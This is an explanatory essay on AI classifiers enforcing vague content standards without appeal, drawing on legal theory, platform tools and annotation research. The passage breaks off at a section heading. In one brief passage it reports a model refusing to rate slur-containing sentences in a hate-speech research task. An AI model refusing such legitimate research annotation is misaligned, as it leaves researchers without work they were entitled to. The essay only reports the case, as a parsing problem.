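# Enforcing vague conduct standards with AI classifiers when there is no appeal

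## Rules, standards and final decisions by machine

Online platforms write down how their users should behave, AI developers do the same for their models, and both increasingly use software to check compliance. Software can check a 300-word limit by counting, but deciding whether a comment is "substantive" or shows "good taste" requires judgment in each case. On most forums, volunteer moderators used to make that judgment. Now it is often made by a classifier, a model that assigns content to a category such as "violates" or "does not violate". Enforcing vague requirements this way causes more problems when the classifier gives only a yes or no and the person affected can't contest it.

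An invented forum makes the problem easier to follow. It receives 1,000,000 comments a day. Its operators have written one sentence of policy: comments must be substantive and in good taste. A language model compares each comment with that sentence and removes the ones that fail. No human looks at the removals, and authors cannot appeal. Three comments come in:

- Comment A reads "lol no".
- Comment B is a one-line joke that makes a real point.
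- Comment C is long and polite, and says nothing.

Most people would remove A without much thought. B looks like a violation and C looks like a good comment, but a careful reader would probably reach the opposite conclusion about each.

### Rules and standards

In legal theory, "no more than 300 words" is a rule and "be substantive" is a standard. Anyone can check the conditions of a rule with little judgement, whereas a standard leaves the judge to decide what counts. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anybody acts, while an adjudicator decides the content of a standard afterwards, when considering what somebody did. For example, "do not exceed 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard.

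Kaplow treats how detailed a norm is as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard, a distinction he repeats in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can be as crude as "at least twenty words" or run to forty clauses, and a standard can be one adjective or a page of factors to weigh. So making a vague policy longer doesn't necessarily make it more of a rule.

Kaplow's economic argument is that rules cost more to write, because somebody has to think the cases through in advance, while standards cost more to apply and cost more for people who want to know beforehand whether they are about to break one. The choice therefore depends heavily on how many cases there are. In a simplified version, let W be the extra cost of writing the rule, s the cost of applying the standard to one case, r the cost of applying the rule to one case, and n the number of cases. The rule is cheaper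 for the enforcer when n(s − r) > W. With human moderators, the example forum would meet this condition by a wide margin. At thirty seconds a comment, a million comments take about 8,300 hours, or a full working day for roughly a thousand people, while a word counter costs almost nothing.

A language model can apply a standard such as "be substantive" for a tiny fraction of what a moderator costs. The operator can then afford to use a standard at almost any volume, and the old economic pressure to write rules largely goes away. Commenters still have to guess what "substantive" will turn out to mean, and the model makes that little easier. Kaplow argues that people's conduct tracks rules more closely than standards because they can find out more easily what a rule requires.

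### Why nobody can write the cases down in advance

The operators could try to define beforehand what "substantive" covers. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart doubted that such a definition could ever be complete. In a 1958 exchange with the American legal scholar Lon Fuller, Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or toy cars. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart used the example to argue that rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertainty.

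Hart later described this feature of language as open texture, a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. *The Dynamics of Open Texture* (Kendrick, 2023) defines a predicate F as open-textured if there is some object a such that neither the facts about how people use F nor any facts outside language determine whether a is F. On this definition, somebody could know everything about roller skates and about how English speakers use the word "vehicle", and still be unable to say whether roller skates are vehicles.

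Rules have open texture too. It may be unclear whether a web address counts as a word, or whether a quoted passage counts towards the 300. But these cases are rare enough that the operators can settle them as they arise. With "substantive", a good part of the traffic may be borderline, and B is borderline almost by construction. "Good taste" is probably worse, since two people can disagree about it even when both understand the words.

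Fuller went further in his reply to Hart, arguing that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself, because the judge has to ask what the rule is for. Suppose some patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that a ban on vehicles should keep it out. Something similar can happen to comment A. If a user asks whether anybody has ever got a refund from a certain shop, "lol no" from a person who has tried five times may be the most useful reply in the thread. A is an easy case only if the thread around it is ordinary, and a classifier cannot detect that from the comment alone.

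Communities have reason to write standards despite these difficulties, because rules fail too. Suppose the forum replaces its sentence about substance with a requirement of at least twenty words. The rule correctly removes A, but it wrongly removes B and wrongly keeps C. Lawyers call such a rule overinclusive, because it catches conduct its makers did not want to stop, and underinclusive, because it misses conduct they did. Whoever posted A can also get past the rule by adding eighteen words of padding, whereas a standard sets no fixed threshold to meet. A standard also covers cases that nobody foresaw. A forum that required substance in 2015 already had grounds to remove machine-written filler, years before its moderators would have thought to write a rule about it.

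The people who make this choice are mostly amateurs. Community leaders on Facebook Groups, Discord and Reddit have "enormous leeway and minimal guidance" in what they write, according to *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025). The paper also found that members' perceptions of governance improved immediately after a community added a rule, though the effect diminished after six months. Moderators therefore have some reason to add rules, and a vague rule such as "be civil" is quicker to write than one that defines civility.

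### What courts hold against vague laws

In the United States, courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness. The doctrine addresses lack of fair notice, where an ordinary person cannot tell what the law forbids, and arbitrary enforcement, where a law could mean so many things that officials can pick whom to use it against. Both problems appear in *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a city ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way that annoyed passers-by. The Court reasoned that people differ in what annoys them, so nobody could know what to avoid, and enforcement might depend on whether a particular police officer felt annoyed.

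A criminal statute that required people to "be in good taste" would probably be struck down as too vague. A forum can adopt the same rule because the vagueness doctrine binds governments, not private platforms. There are decent reasons for the difference. A forum can take away a comment or an account but not a person's liberty, and its users can go elsewhere. Still, both complaints apply to the author of B, who had no way of knowing that the joke was out of bounds and cannot tell whether the forum treats similar jokes the same way.

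Automation arguably helps with part of the second complaint, because one model that classifies every comment has no feud with a particular user and doesn't get tired at the end of a shift. But a decision can be arbitrary without malice. If moving a comma would have kept the joke from being removed, its author has much the same grievance as the people on the sidewalk in Cincinnati.

### Standards in use

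Wording of this kind is common on live sites. Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers run by the investment firm Y Combinator, had a guideline in May 2026 that comments should become "more thoughtful and substantive, not less, as a topic gets more divisive". Its guidelines mixed rules that anybody can check, such as not using uppercase for emphasis, with standards that require judgment, such as not posting "shallow dismissals".

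More than a decade of editing has not turned the standards into rules. In 2015 the site added the instruction "Avoid gratuitous negativity". Altman (2015), in *New Hacker News Guideline*, explained that this meant negativity that adds nothing of substance to a comment, which defines one standard by another. The May 2026 list no longer had that phrase and instead included an instruction not to be "rigidly or generically negative". At about the time of Altman's post, a moderator who writes as dang addressed a question close to comment B, which was whether the guidelines ruled out sarcasm. Dang replied that they did not, because they called for civil and substantive comments and some sarcasm was both, but that specifying which was "probably too hard". Dang was describing open texture, which is tolerable on a site where people exercise the judgement and can be reached at an email address given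 in the guidelines.

Substack's *Introducing Reply Rules* describes a system that leaves much less room for conversation. In June 2026 the newsletter platform began to let writers state norms for replies in their own words. MediaPost's *Substack Gives Creators More Control Over How Users Respond* gives the example "Be nice, no spam, no affiliate links", in which "be nice" is a standard and the other two items are much closer to rules. At launch the software learned from the replies that a writer hid, and Substack said it would soon use the written text as guidance too. According to Substack's help page, the software now enforces the writer's standards automatically. It hides a reply that fails them without notifying the writer or the commenter. The writer can find the reply behind a label and unhide it, and the system learns from the correction. Substack normally exempts paid subscribers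 and accounts that the writer follows, so the people most exposed to the classifier are strangers, whose hidden replies the writer has the least reason to look for and restore.

Reddit, a network of forums moderated by volunteers, is trying something similar on a larger scale. Its communities have long relied on Automod, a tool that acts on specific words, phrases or patterns. On 5 August 2026 Reddit announced a wider rollout of Rules Hub, which uses large language models to judge whether a post or comment matches the "intent" of a community's rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Reddit uses "rule" for everything on a community's list, including what lawyers would call standards. Rules Hub attempts to look beyond a rule's wording to its intent, as Fuller, in the 1958 debate, thought judges had to do.

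Moderators still write the rules and choose what happens when the model finds a violation. Social Media Today quotes Reddit's three options as "send to queue, filter, or remove". The choice matters a good deal if the model has misread comment B. A queued comment usually stays visible while it waits for a moderator, and a filtered one is hidden until a moderator approves it. Removal takes the joke down without requiring anyone to review it. Moderators can test a rule on older posts before switching it on and later read logs that show why the system acted.

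Reddit had tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities by the time of the announcement. It opened the tool to newly created communities first, and Horne notes that the company did not consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones. Reddit plans for Rules Hub and two companion tools to eventually take over Automod's enforcement functions. It has promised not to change existing enforcement workflows until it has tested the replacements with moderators, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

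Some moderators were unimpressed. One replied to the announcement that "Automod is load bearing," and ZURB reports that, by the same moderator's count, Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. That is one person's count for one community, so 25% is not a general coverage rate. Reddit did confirm that some rules had been unsupported. In its 10 September changelog, reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), it announced improvements that let the tool cover some rules it "couldn't previously support", and warned that rules which had been off might now come on. Coverage is also a weaker test than accuracy, because a tool can support a rule and still apply it badly. The August, September and October changelogs give no error rate for Rules Hub.

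Authors also may not be told about a removal. In October Reddit began a small test of automatic notices to people whose posts were removed, but it covers only posts that a moderator removed by hand, not comments or anything removed by Rules Hub. The notices link to the post and give no reason. An author who notices a removal can still write to the community's moderators, so Rules Hub, even on its harshest setting, differs from the example forum.

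### Three conditions together

The example forum combines a vague standard, a binary outcome and no appeal. Each is fairly common and, on its own, fairly harmless.

Final, binary decisions do little damage when the norm is a word limit. An author whose comment is removed can count the words, shorten it and post again, and anyone else can check the operator's decision. When the norm is vague, neither is possible. The author of B doesn't know what to change, and may reasonably conclude that the forum dislikes jokes, the opinion behind this one, or the author.

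Binary enforcement, where the only outcomes are keep and remove, adds a different kind of problem because it allows no intermediate response to borderline cases. A human moderator can leave a doubtful joke up with a warning, ask the poster to add a sentence, or move the comment lower on the page. The example forum must treat B exactly as it treats A or exactly as it treats a good comment, even though experienced moderators might well disagree about B. The result doesn't show any doubt there was in the model's judgement.

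The lack of an appeal makes both of these last. Kaplow observes that a standard can harden into something like a rule when the first decision serves as a precedent for later ones. An appeal can create such a precedent. The person who wrote B argues that the joke had a point, somebody agrees and writes down why, and the next commenter has a case to cite. On the example forum, nobody writes down any reasons. After three years the model's decisions may be very consistent, but "substantive" will be as vague to commenters as it was on the first day. The operators learn little either, because often only the people whose comments were wrongly removed know about the mistake. European law obliges many platforms to hear such complaints, but a forum outside its reach can run this way indefinitely. If the example forum's model is wrong about one comment in a hundred, it makes 10,000 mistakes a day. Readers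 can see the ones like C, which stay on the page.

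## How people disagree when they apply a vague standard

Calling the removal of comment B a mistake requires a correct answer to compare it with. For "substantive and in good taste", the only answers are the opinions of people who read the comment, and those opinions differ. Developers train and test classifiers on examples labelled by annotators, so disagreement among annotators limits what it can mean for a classifier to be right.

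### Agreement beyond chance

When violations are rare, almost any two judges will give the same answer in most cases, so how often they agree is a poor measure of how similarly they apply a standard. Suppose two moderators each flag 10% of the example forum's comments and agree on 90% of all comments. If each had flagged 10% at random, they would still have agreed on 82%, made up of the 1% they both flagged and the 81% they both passed.

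Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts this chance level. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Here, 0.44 means both moderators flag the same 5% of comments, and each flags a further 5% that the other would keep. Each would remove 100,000 comments a day, and half of those removals would depend on which moderator was on duty.

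Nobody has settled how high kappa should be. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They found no accepted threshold for good agreement, and some interviewees pursued high agreement mainly because outsiders expected to see it. They also warn that agreement doesn't prove labels are correct, since annotators can share a misreading, as when two moderators agree about comment B because they both remove every joke.

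### Disputes between Reddit moderators

The nearest real counterpart to the example forum is a Reddit community, where several moderators apply one list of rules to the same stream of comments. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 communities that had chosen to publish them. The logs contain 4,272,178 approvals and removals, covering about 3.7 million comments. The researchers counted a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on it.

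Disputed cases account for 13.54% of the actions, which the paper describes as one case in seven. The share of comments that are disputed must be smaller, because each dispute involves at least two actions. The 578,251 actions in disputed cases can therefore cover at most about 289,000 comments, or 8% of the total.

The paper reports that 46% of disputed cases include a bot, but also that 87% of disputed sequences begin with a bot and end with a human. These can't both be shares of cases. The 46% is most likely the share of individual actions that bots took. In a typical dispute, a bot removes a comment and a human restores it, so each takes one action. If every disputed case had exactly two steps, the paper's breakdown of sequences would put the bots' share of actions at about 48%. Alipour and colleagues don't confirm this reading. The headline result in the published abstract is that "almost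 half" of disputed cases involve automation, but the true share is probably about nine in ten.

We can therefore learn little about vague standards from most of these disputes. In one, the keyword tool Automod removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren", so a human who restores the comment is correcting the filter's mistake. Only 7.79% of the disputed sequences began and ended with a human.

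The disputes recorded between human moderators are a minimum, and the real rate of disagreement could be several times higher. The log contains 4.27 million actions on 3.7 million comments, so most comments got one action and no second opinion. A moderator who would have decided differently appears in the log only if they took the trouble to overrule a colleague, so the log is not good evidence that moderators nearly always agree.

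Moderators or bots had recorded an interpretable reason for about 594,000 comments. Format rules, such as limits on length, made up almost 11% of undisputed cases and rarely led to a dispute. Trolling made up nearly 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and "brigading" (users of one community joining forces to disrupt another) were also more common among the disputes. This roughly fits the distinction between rules and standards, since trolling depends on the commenter's intent.

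Low-effort comments were another recurring theme. One disputed comment read, in full, "Keanu moment", which has about as little substance as comment A. Alipour and colleagues analyzed themes only in disputed comments, so their analysis doesn't show how often low-effort comments cause disputes.

When one human moderator overruled another, the one who overruled had on average 51 more days of experience in the role. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. Rank could also explain it, since a newcomer may hesitate to reverse a senior moderator's decision regardless of the merits.

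The researchers also tested whether language models could predict the final decision. For each community they drew 1,000 cases, half disputed and half not, with equal numbers of approvals and removals. They gave six models the comment and the community's name, description and rules. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines the share of a model's calls that were right with the share of true cases it found, averaged over approvals and removals. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced set. Llama 70B, the best model overall, scored about 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on cases disputed among humans.

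The lower score may have causes other than human disagreement. Llama 70B also scored 0.51 on undisputed cases involving bots, perhaps because bots often act on facts outside the text, such as the age of an account. The models also didn't see the surrounding thread, and a comment like "lol no" is hard for anyone to judge without it.

The abstract also calls work on improving the models "unpromising", which seems too strong. That claim rests mainly on a measure of difficulty that came from training RoBERTa, a small language model, on the comments' text alone. Newer models have since outperformed all six models in the test. Improvement does have a limit, though, because the "correct" answer in a disputed case was simply the last action taken, and at least one moderator had decided the opposite. A better model might predict which moderator would prevail, but no model could match both decisions.

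The sample has other limits. Most of the 24 communities deal with politics or other controversial subjects, and all 24 volunteered to publish their logs. The data stop on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bots are mostly keyword filters rather than the kind of language models that now power Reddit's Rules Hub.

### Two committees for the same paper

Moderators often work under time pressure, which might explain some of their disagreement. Reviewers for scientific conferences have weeks to review, know the field and discuss each paper with colleagues. They also judge quality, which is closer to "substantive" than trolling is. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how well reviewers agree by sending the same papers to two independent committees.

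In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers had two committees independently review about a tenth of the conference's 1,678 submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9% (the paper's text gives 25.0%). These counts give a kappa of about 0.33.

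*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times the size. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate, which gives a kappa of about 0.35. Growth had apparently not made reviewing noisier. In both years, though, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

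The 2021 organisers then asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, and received comments on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the multiple-choice answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. Another 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and 7% thought the other committee had been right. Part of the inconsistency therefore comes from forcing close calls into two categories. When Beygelzimer and colleagues treated papers marked as near misses or bare passes as compatible with the neighbouring decision, the inconsistency rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%.

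But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously, so a unanimous vote by a few people is weaker evidence that a case is clear than it seems.

Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, a vaguer task that many were unsure how to do. Of the 882 duplicated papers, one committee's reviewers flagged 23 and the other's flagged 22, with only three in common. Raw agreement was about 96%, but kappa was only about 0.11. An operator who reported only the 96% would greatly overstate how consistently reviewers understood the question.

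Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the 2014 disagreement was opinion. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's particular view of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Harshness is the easiest part to correct, but it accounts for less than a tenth of the total. Once they removed it, about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

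Reviewing a paper is harder than judging a comment, and some authors in 2021 put more effort into answering whichever committee looked friendlier, which may have made the committees disagree more. The conference results therefore don't provide a kappa for "be substantive", but they make it hard to argue that forum moderators would have agreed if they had had more time and expertise.

Cortes and Lawrence are also wary of consistency as a goal. Two committees that ranked papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that if some errors are inevitable, varied judges may at least keep one type of paper from being rejected every time. One moderator in three might give comment B a fair hearing, but on the example forum, where one model makes every decision, jokes of that type may never be allowed.

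### Why annotators disagree

Operators can fix some kinds of disagreement but not others, and kappa does not distinguish between them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates disagreement into failures to carry out the task, ambiguity in the policy, and differences in values. Harvey and colleagues add cases where the item contains too little information for anyone to judge.

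The simplest cause of disagreement is carelessness. A tired annotator sees that comment B is one line long and flags it without understanding its point. Annotators also disagree when some of them misunderstand the task. Oesterling and colleagues examined 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge only whether the chatbot's reply was safe, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded well. Better training or clearer instructions would probably prevent most of these errors.

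Other raters had understood the task but disagreed because the policy had a gap. When a user said something objectionable and the chatbot changed the subject, some raters considered that safe and others wanted an explicit refusal. On the example forum, the equivalent question is whether a joke can count as substance. The operators could settle that by adding a sentence to the standard, whereas more careful annotation would not.

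Annotators can also disagree because they lack context. An annotator who sees "lol no" without the thread has to guess what the author was replying to. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) describes raters who fill such gaps in different ways, and cites earlier research in which most judgements changed once raters saw the background. Rewording the policy won't fix this, so operators have to show annotators the thread.

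People's values still differ after all of these repairs. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to rate how harmful AI-generated images were, and analysed the 5,372 comments they left. The form covered bias, violence and sexual content, but annotators also objected to distorted faces, poor image quality and things they found disgusting. One called a picture of a boy playing near a railing "distasteful". Annotators applied their own taste even though the task never mentioned it, and they would presumably do so much more if the policy required "good taste".

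Raters' identity and experience also affect these judgements. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, cites evidence that annotators' backgrounds and beliefs significantly shape how they label toxicity and hate speech. In one conversation that Oesterling and colleagues examined, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied warmly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports an earlier finding that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement about offensive language.

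Managers can do harm when they misjudge why annotators disagree. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions were ambiguous, the next group of annotators would have disagreed just as much.

Letting annotators discuss their disagreements can help identify the cause. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a test set of posts from the social network Bluesky. Two annotators labelled a random sample of the posts and disagreed on 31. Discussion resolved 21 of these and led to clearer guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other ten. Most disagreements across the full dataset concerned rude, intolerant or threatening content. Discussion probably cleared up many misunderstandings, although an annotator may also defer to a more confident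 colleague without changing their mind.

Asking the same annotators again some weeks later would reveal more about why they disagree. If an annotator flags comment B in March and passes it in April, the difference is noise or a change of mind. If two annotators each repeat their earlier answers and still disagree with each other, they probably have different standards. Few researchers run this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that reported one, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

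Oesterling and colleagues infer each annotator's standard from the labels. They mark which concepts appear in each conversation, such as a mention of weapons or a chatbot changing the subject. Then, for each annotator, they fit a small set of readable rules that predicts that person's decisions. Comparing two people's rules can show that only one of them treats a change of subject as unsafe. The method needs no extra work from annotators, but the rules only approximate what people were thinking.

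Oesterling and colleagues point out that clearing up an ambiguity often means taking sides on a question of values, so operators can face an awkward decision even after a good diagnosis. If the forum's operators add "jokes do not count as substance", their policy becomes clearer and annotators will agree more, but the operators will have decided, without open debate, against people who value jokes.

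### Asking for an opinion or for a set reading

Before anyone labels a comment, the operators have to choose whether to ask annotators for their own view or have them apply an interpretation that someone else has set. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. Descriptive labelling works like an opinion survey, in which disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive labelling, disagreement means that an annotator made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap.

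To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

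| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The annotators given a short definition were told to apply it rather than their own feelings, but they agreed with each other no more than annotators who were free to follow their feelings. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same tweets. With so little guidance, annotators apparently fell back on their own views. The example forum is in a similar position, because its standard, "substantive and in good taste", is shorter than most definitions. Labels collected under it would probably record the annotators' opinions while appearing to enforce a policy.

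Detailed guidelines raised kappa a great deal, at least for hate speech, which people have already defined at length. It is less clear that anyone could write equally effective guidelines for good taste. A kappa of 0.78 shows that annotators applied the same reading of the standard, but it doesn't measure whether that reading was good. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing the reading down, because outsiders can then examine and dispute it.

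According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators generally don't record which guideline led them to a label. A classifier trained on those labels isn't given the annotators' reasons, which makes it harder to tell the author of comment B why the joke was removed.

### What majority voting hides

Operators usually deal with the remaining disagreement by asking several annotators and keeping the majority answer. Suppose that 60% of the people who might judge comment B would call it a violation. A panel of five, picked at random, calls it a violation whenever at least three members do:

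P(3 or more of 5) = 10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The panel condemns the joke 68% of the time. Two such panels would disagree about 43% of the time (2 × 0.68 × 0.32), compared with 48% for two individuals, so the eight extra people make the decisions only slightly more consistent.

The dataset doesn't show this disagreement, because it holds only one label for comment B, and that label looks the same as one on which everybody agreed. The vote on B would have been three to two in 58% of panels, and replacing one annotator could have reversed it. When a developer tests a classifier against these labels, its score on B will depend largely on who happened to be on the panel.

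Larger panels reach the same verdict more often. With 101 members, the panel would call B a violation about 98% of the time. But 40% of people would still think the joke was fine, and the larger panel would outvote them more reliably. If the same people are outvoted on every joke, the classifier learns the majority's sense of humour and applies it to everyone.

Scoring a classifier against annotators' combined labels can overstate its performance, because those labels leave out the people who disagree with the majority. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a test of toxicity detection, scored on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A model scored 0.95 against the usual combined labels, but the same model scored 0.73 once the test took account of annotators outside the majority.

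Annotators rarely all agree in most datasets. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of online posts that people had rated for hate speech, acceptability, offensiveness or violence. Annotators were unanimous on 36% of the posts rated for violence, 11% of those rated for acceptability, and 2% or fewer in the other two sets. Unanimity was harder to reach than in a yes-or-no task because the ratings used four- or five-point scales, and the offensiveness set had about 32 annotators per post. Even so, a single label is a poor description of what these people thought.

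Discarding the difficult examples doesn't solve the problem either. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that posts with low agreement were still useful for training and that their labels were not random. These are also the posts a classifier most needs to be trained on.

### Other ways to combine labels

The least drastic alternative is to keep the spread of votes. Comment B goes into the dataset as "60% violation", and developers train the classifier to predict that percentage. An operator can then have one policy for comments people disagree about and another for comments nearly everyone would remove.

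The estimate is imprecise when each item has few annotators. With five, a true share of 60% will often show up as 40% or 80%. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) cites advice to use at least 12 to 15 annotators per item, which few operators would pay for across a large dataset. Röttger and colleagues think dozens or even hundreds may be needed to represent a population's views on each item.

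A classifier's own confidence may not reveal which comments divide people. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested one inexpensive commercial model on 142,658 comments, each with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. The model's confidence had almost no relationship with human disagreement (a rank correlation of −0.04). When the model gave a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic.

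Yadav raised the correlation to 0.60 by asking the same model narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, and measuring the model's uncertainty across the answers. This method helped two general-purpose models but not systems built specifically to detect toxicity, and its benefit depended on which comments were sampled.

Lai and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern in four small and medium-sized language models, which did become more uncertain as annotators disagreed more. The two results come from different models and measures of uncertainty, so they don't directly contradict each other. An operator would have to test the model it uses. The larger models that Lai and colleagues tested were also more confident than the smaller ones when choosing a label that no annotator had given.

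Even with a record of how annotators split, someone must decide whose opinions should count, and jury learning makes that choice explicit. Gordon and colleagues train a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The operator then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws annotators who fit that description, predicts each one's vote and combines the votes. It repeats the draw many times to show how much the verdict depends on the particular jurors. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision.

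Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for classifying toxic comments. The moderators chose 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default. These changes altered 14% of the classifications. Whoever recruits the annotators is therefore making a policy decision, even if they don't realize it.

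The system predicts each juror's vote without showing that person the comment, so the prediction can be wrong. The method also needs personal information about annotators, which Villate-Castillo and colleagues note is often sensitive or unavailable, and people in the same demographic group may disagree with one another. For a forum that wants good taste, demographic groups may not be the right ones to balance, since regulars and newcomers might differ more about comment B than men and women do. Still, the operator has to write down who is on the jury, which gives users an explicit choice to dispute that they wouldn't have with a majority vote among whoever signed up.

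Conformal prediction lets the classifier return more than one label when it is unsure. The operator sets aside some comments that people have labelled and scores how poorly the model's prediction fits each human label. A common score is one minus the probability that the model gave to that label. Suppose there are 999 such comments and the operator wants the returned labels to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. The operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th. If that score is 0.7, the system returns every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

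A comment that the model rates 95% likely to be a violation gets one label, while a comment rated 60% likely gets both "violation" and "acceptable", and the system can pass it to a person. Villate-Castillo and colleagues also predict how much annotators would disagree about the comment, and let moderators decide how much predicted disagreement should trigger a review. In their tests, one model trained on both tasks worked better than separate models.

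The 90% is an average over all comments, so the system could do much worse on jokes and better on spam. It also holds only while new comments resemble the ones set aside, and the topics on a forum change. The deeper problem with a vague standard is that the "correct label" in the guarantee is whatever the annotators recorded. If they voted three to two, the guarantee is about including a label that another panel would quite possibly have reversed. Lai and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring the model against each annotator separately. The example forum also has nobody to review comments that come back with both labels, so it still needs some way to choose between keeping and removing them.

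## How consistently language models apply a written standard

An operator who can't get annotators to agree can now replace them with a general-purpose language model, which is given the written policy and asked to judge each comment against it, as in the example forum. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025), a paper from Spotify, gave this approach its name. Replacing the annotators doesn't resolve their disagreements over "substantive", because the model's judgments still depend on some reading of the word, which nobody at the forum chose.

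### From the policy text to the removal

The forum deletes comment B in five steps. Its software puts the policy text into a prompt, along with an instruction to act as a moderator and return a category. It then adds context, which might include the thread or the author's earlier comments, but on the example forum is only the comment itself. The model writes an output. A small program parses the output, turning it into a category the forum recognises. If the category is "violates", the software deletes the comment.

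The model has other instructions besides the policy text. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe "prompt stacks", in which a model's developer ranks its own instructions above those of any business that uses the model. The forum's operators add one layer to this stack and don't control the rest.

The way software parses a model's reply can decide a case. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) asked language models to rate text for hate speech and reply in a fixed form, such as "F,1" for an acceptable sentence with the lowest rating. Mistral Large, one of the models, often refused to rate sentences that contained a slur. The example forum would have to count each refusal as either keep or remove, so a programmer's default setting would decide those cases. Palla and colleagues restricted their model's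 output to a list of allowed categories, which avoids refusals but forces the model to choose a category even when none fits.

If somebody later asks why B disappeared, the operators may be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the wording, the model's reading of it, or the combination. Palla and colleagues also point out that a training set offers some protection against misreadings, because thousands of other labels dilute one annotator's misunderstanding. A prompt lacks this protection, so if the model takes "substantive" to mean "long", it will do so for all million comments.

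### What consistency can mean

A model can be consistent with itself, with other models, or with the people whose standard it is supposed to apply. Researchers test whether a model agrees with itself by running the same comment through it again, or rewording the prompt without changing the meaning, and counting the verdicts that change. They test agreement between models by giving several models the same comments and measuring how often the verdicts differ. They test agreement with people by comparing the model's verdicts with those of the forum's moderators or members, or of annotators who stand in for them.

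When violations are rare, researchers usually compare a model with people using precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the model flags. F1, which the Reddit study used in an averaged form, combines the two.

Good results on one kind of consistency are weak evidence of the others. A model that removed every comment under ten words would make the same decision each time it was given the same comment, and a second model with the same rule would make the same decisions, but both would remove comment B and keep comment C.

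### Rerunning and rewording

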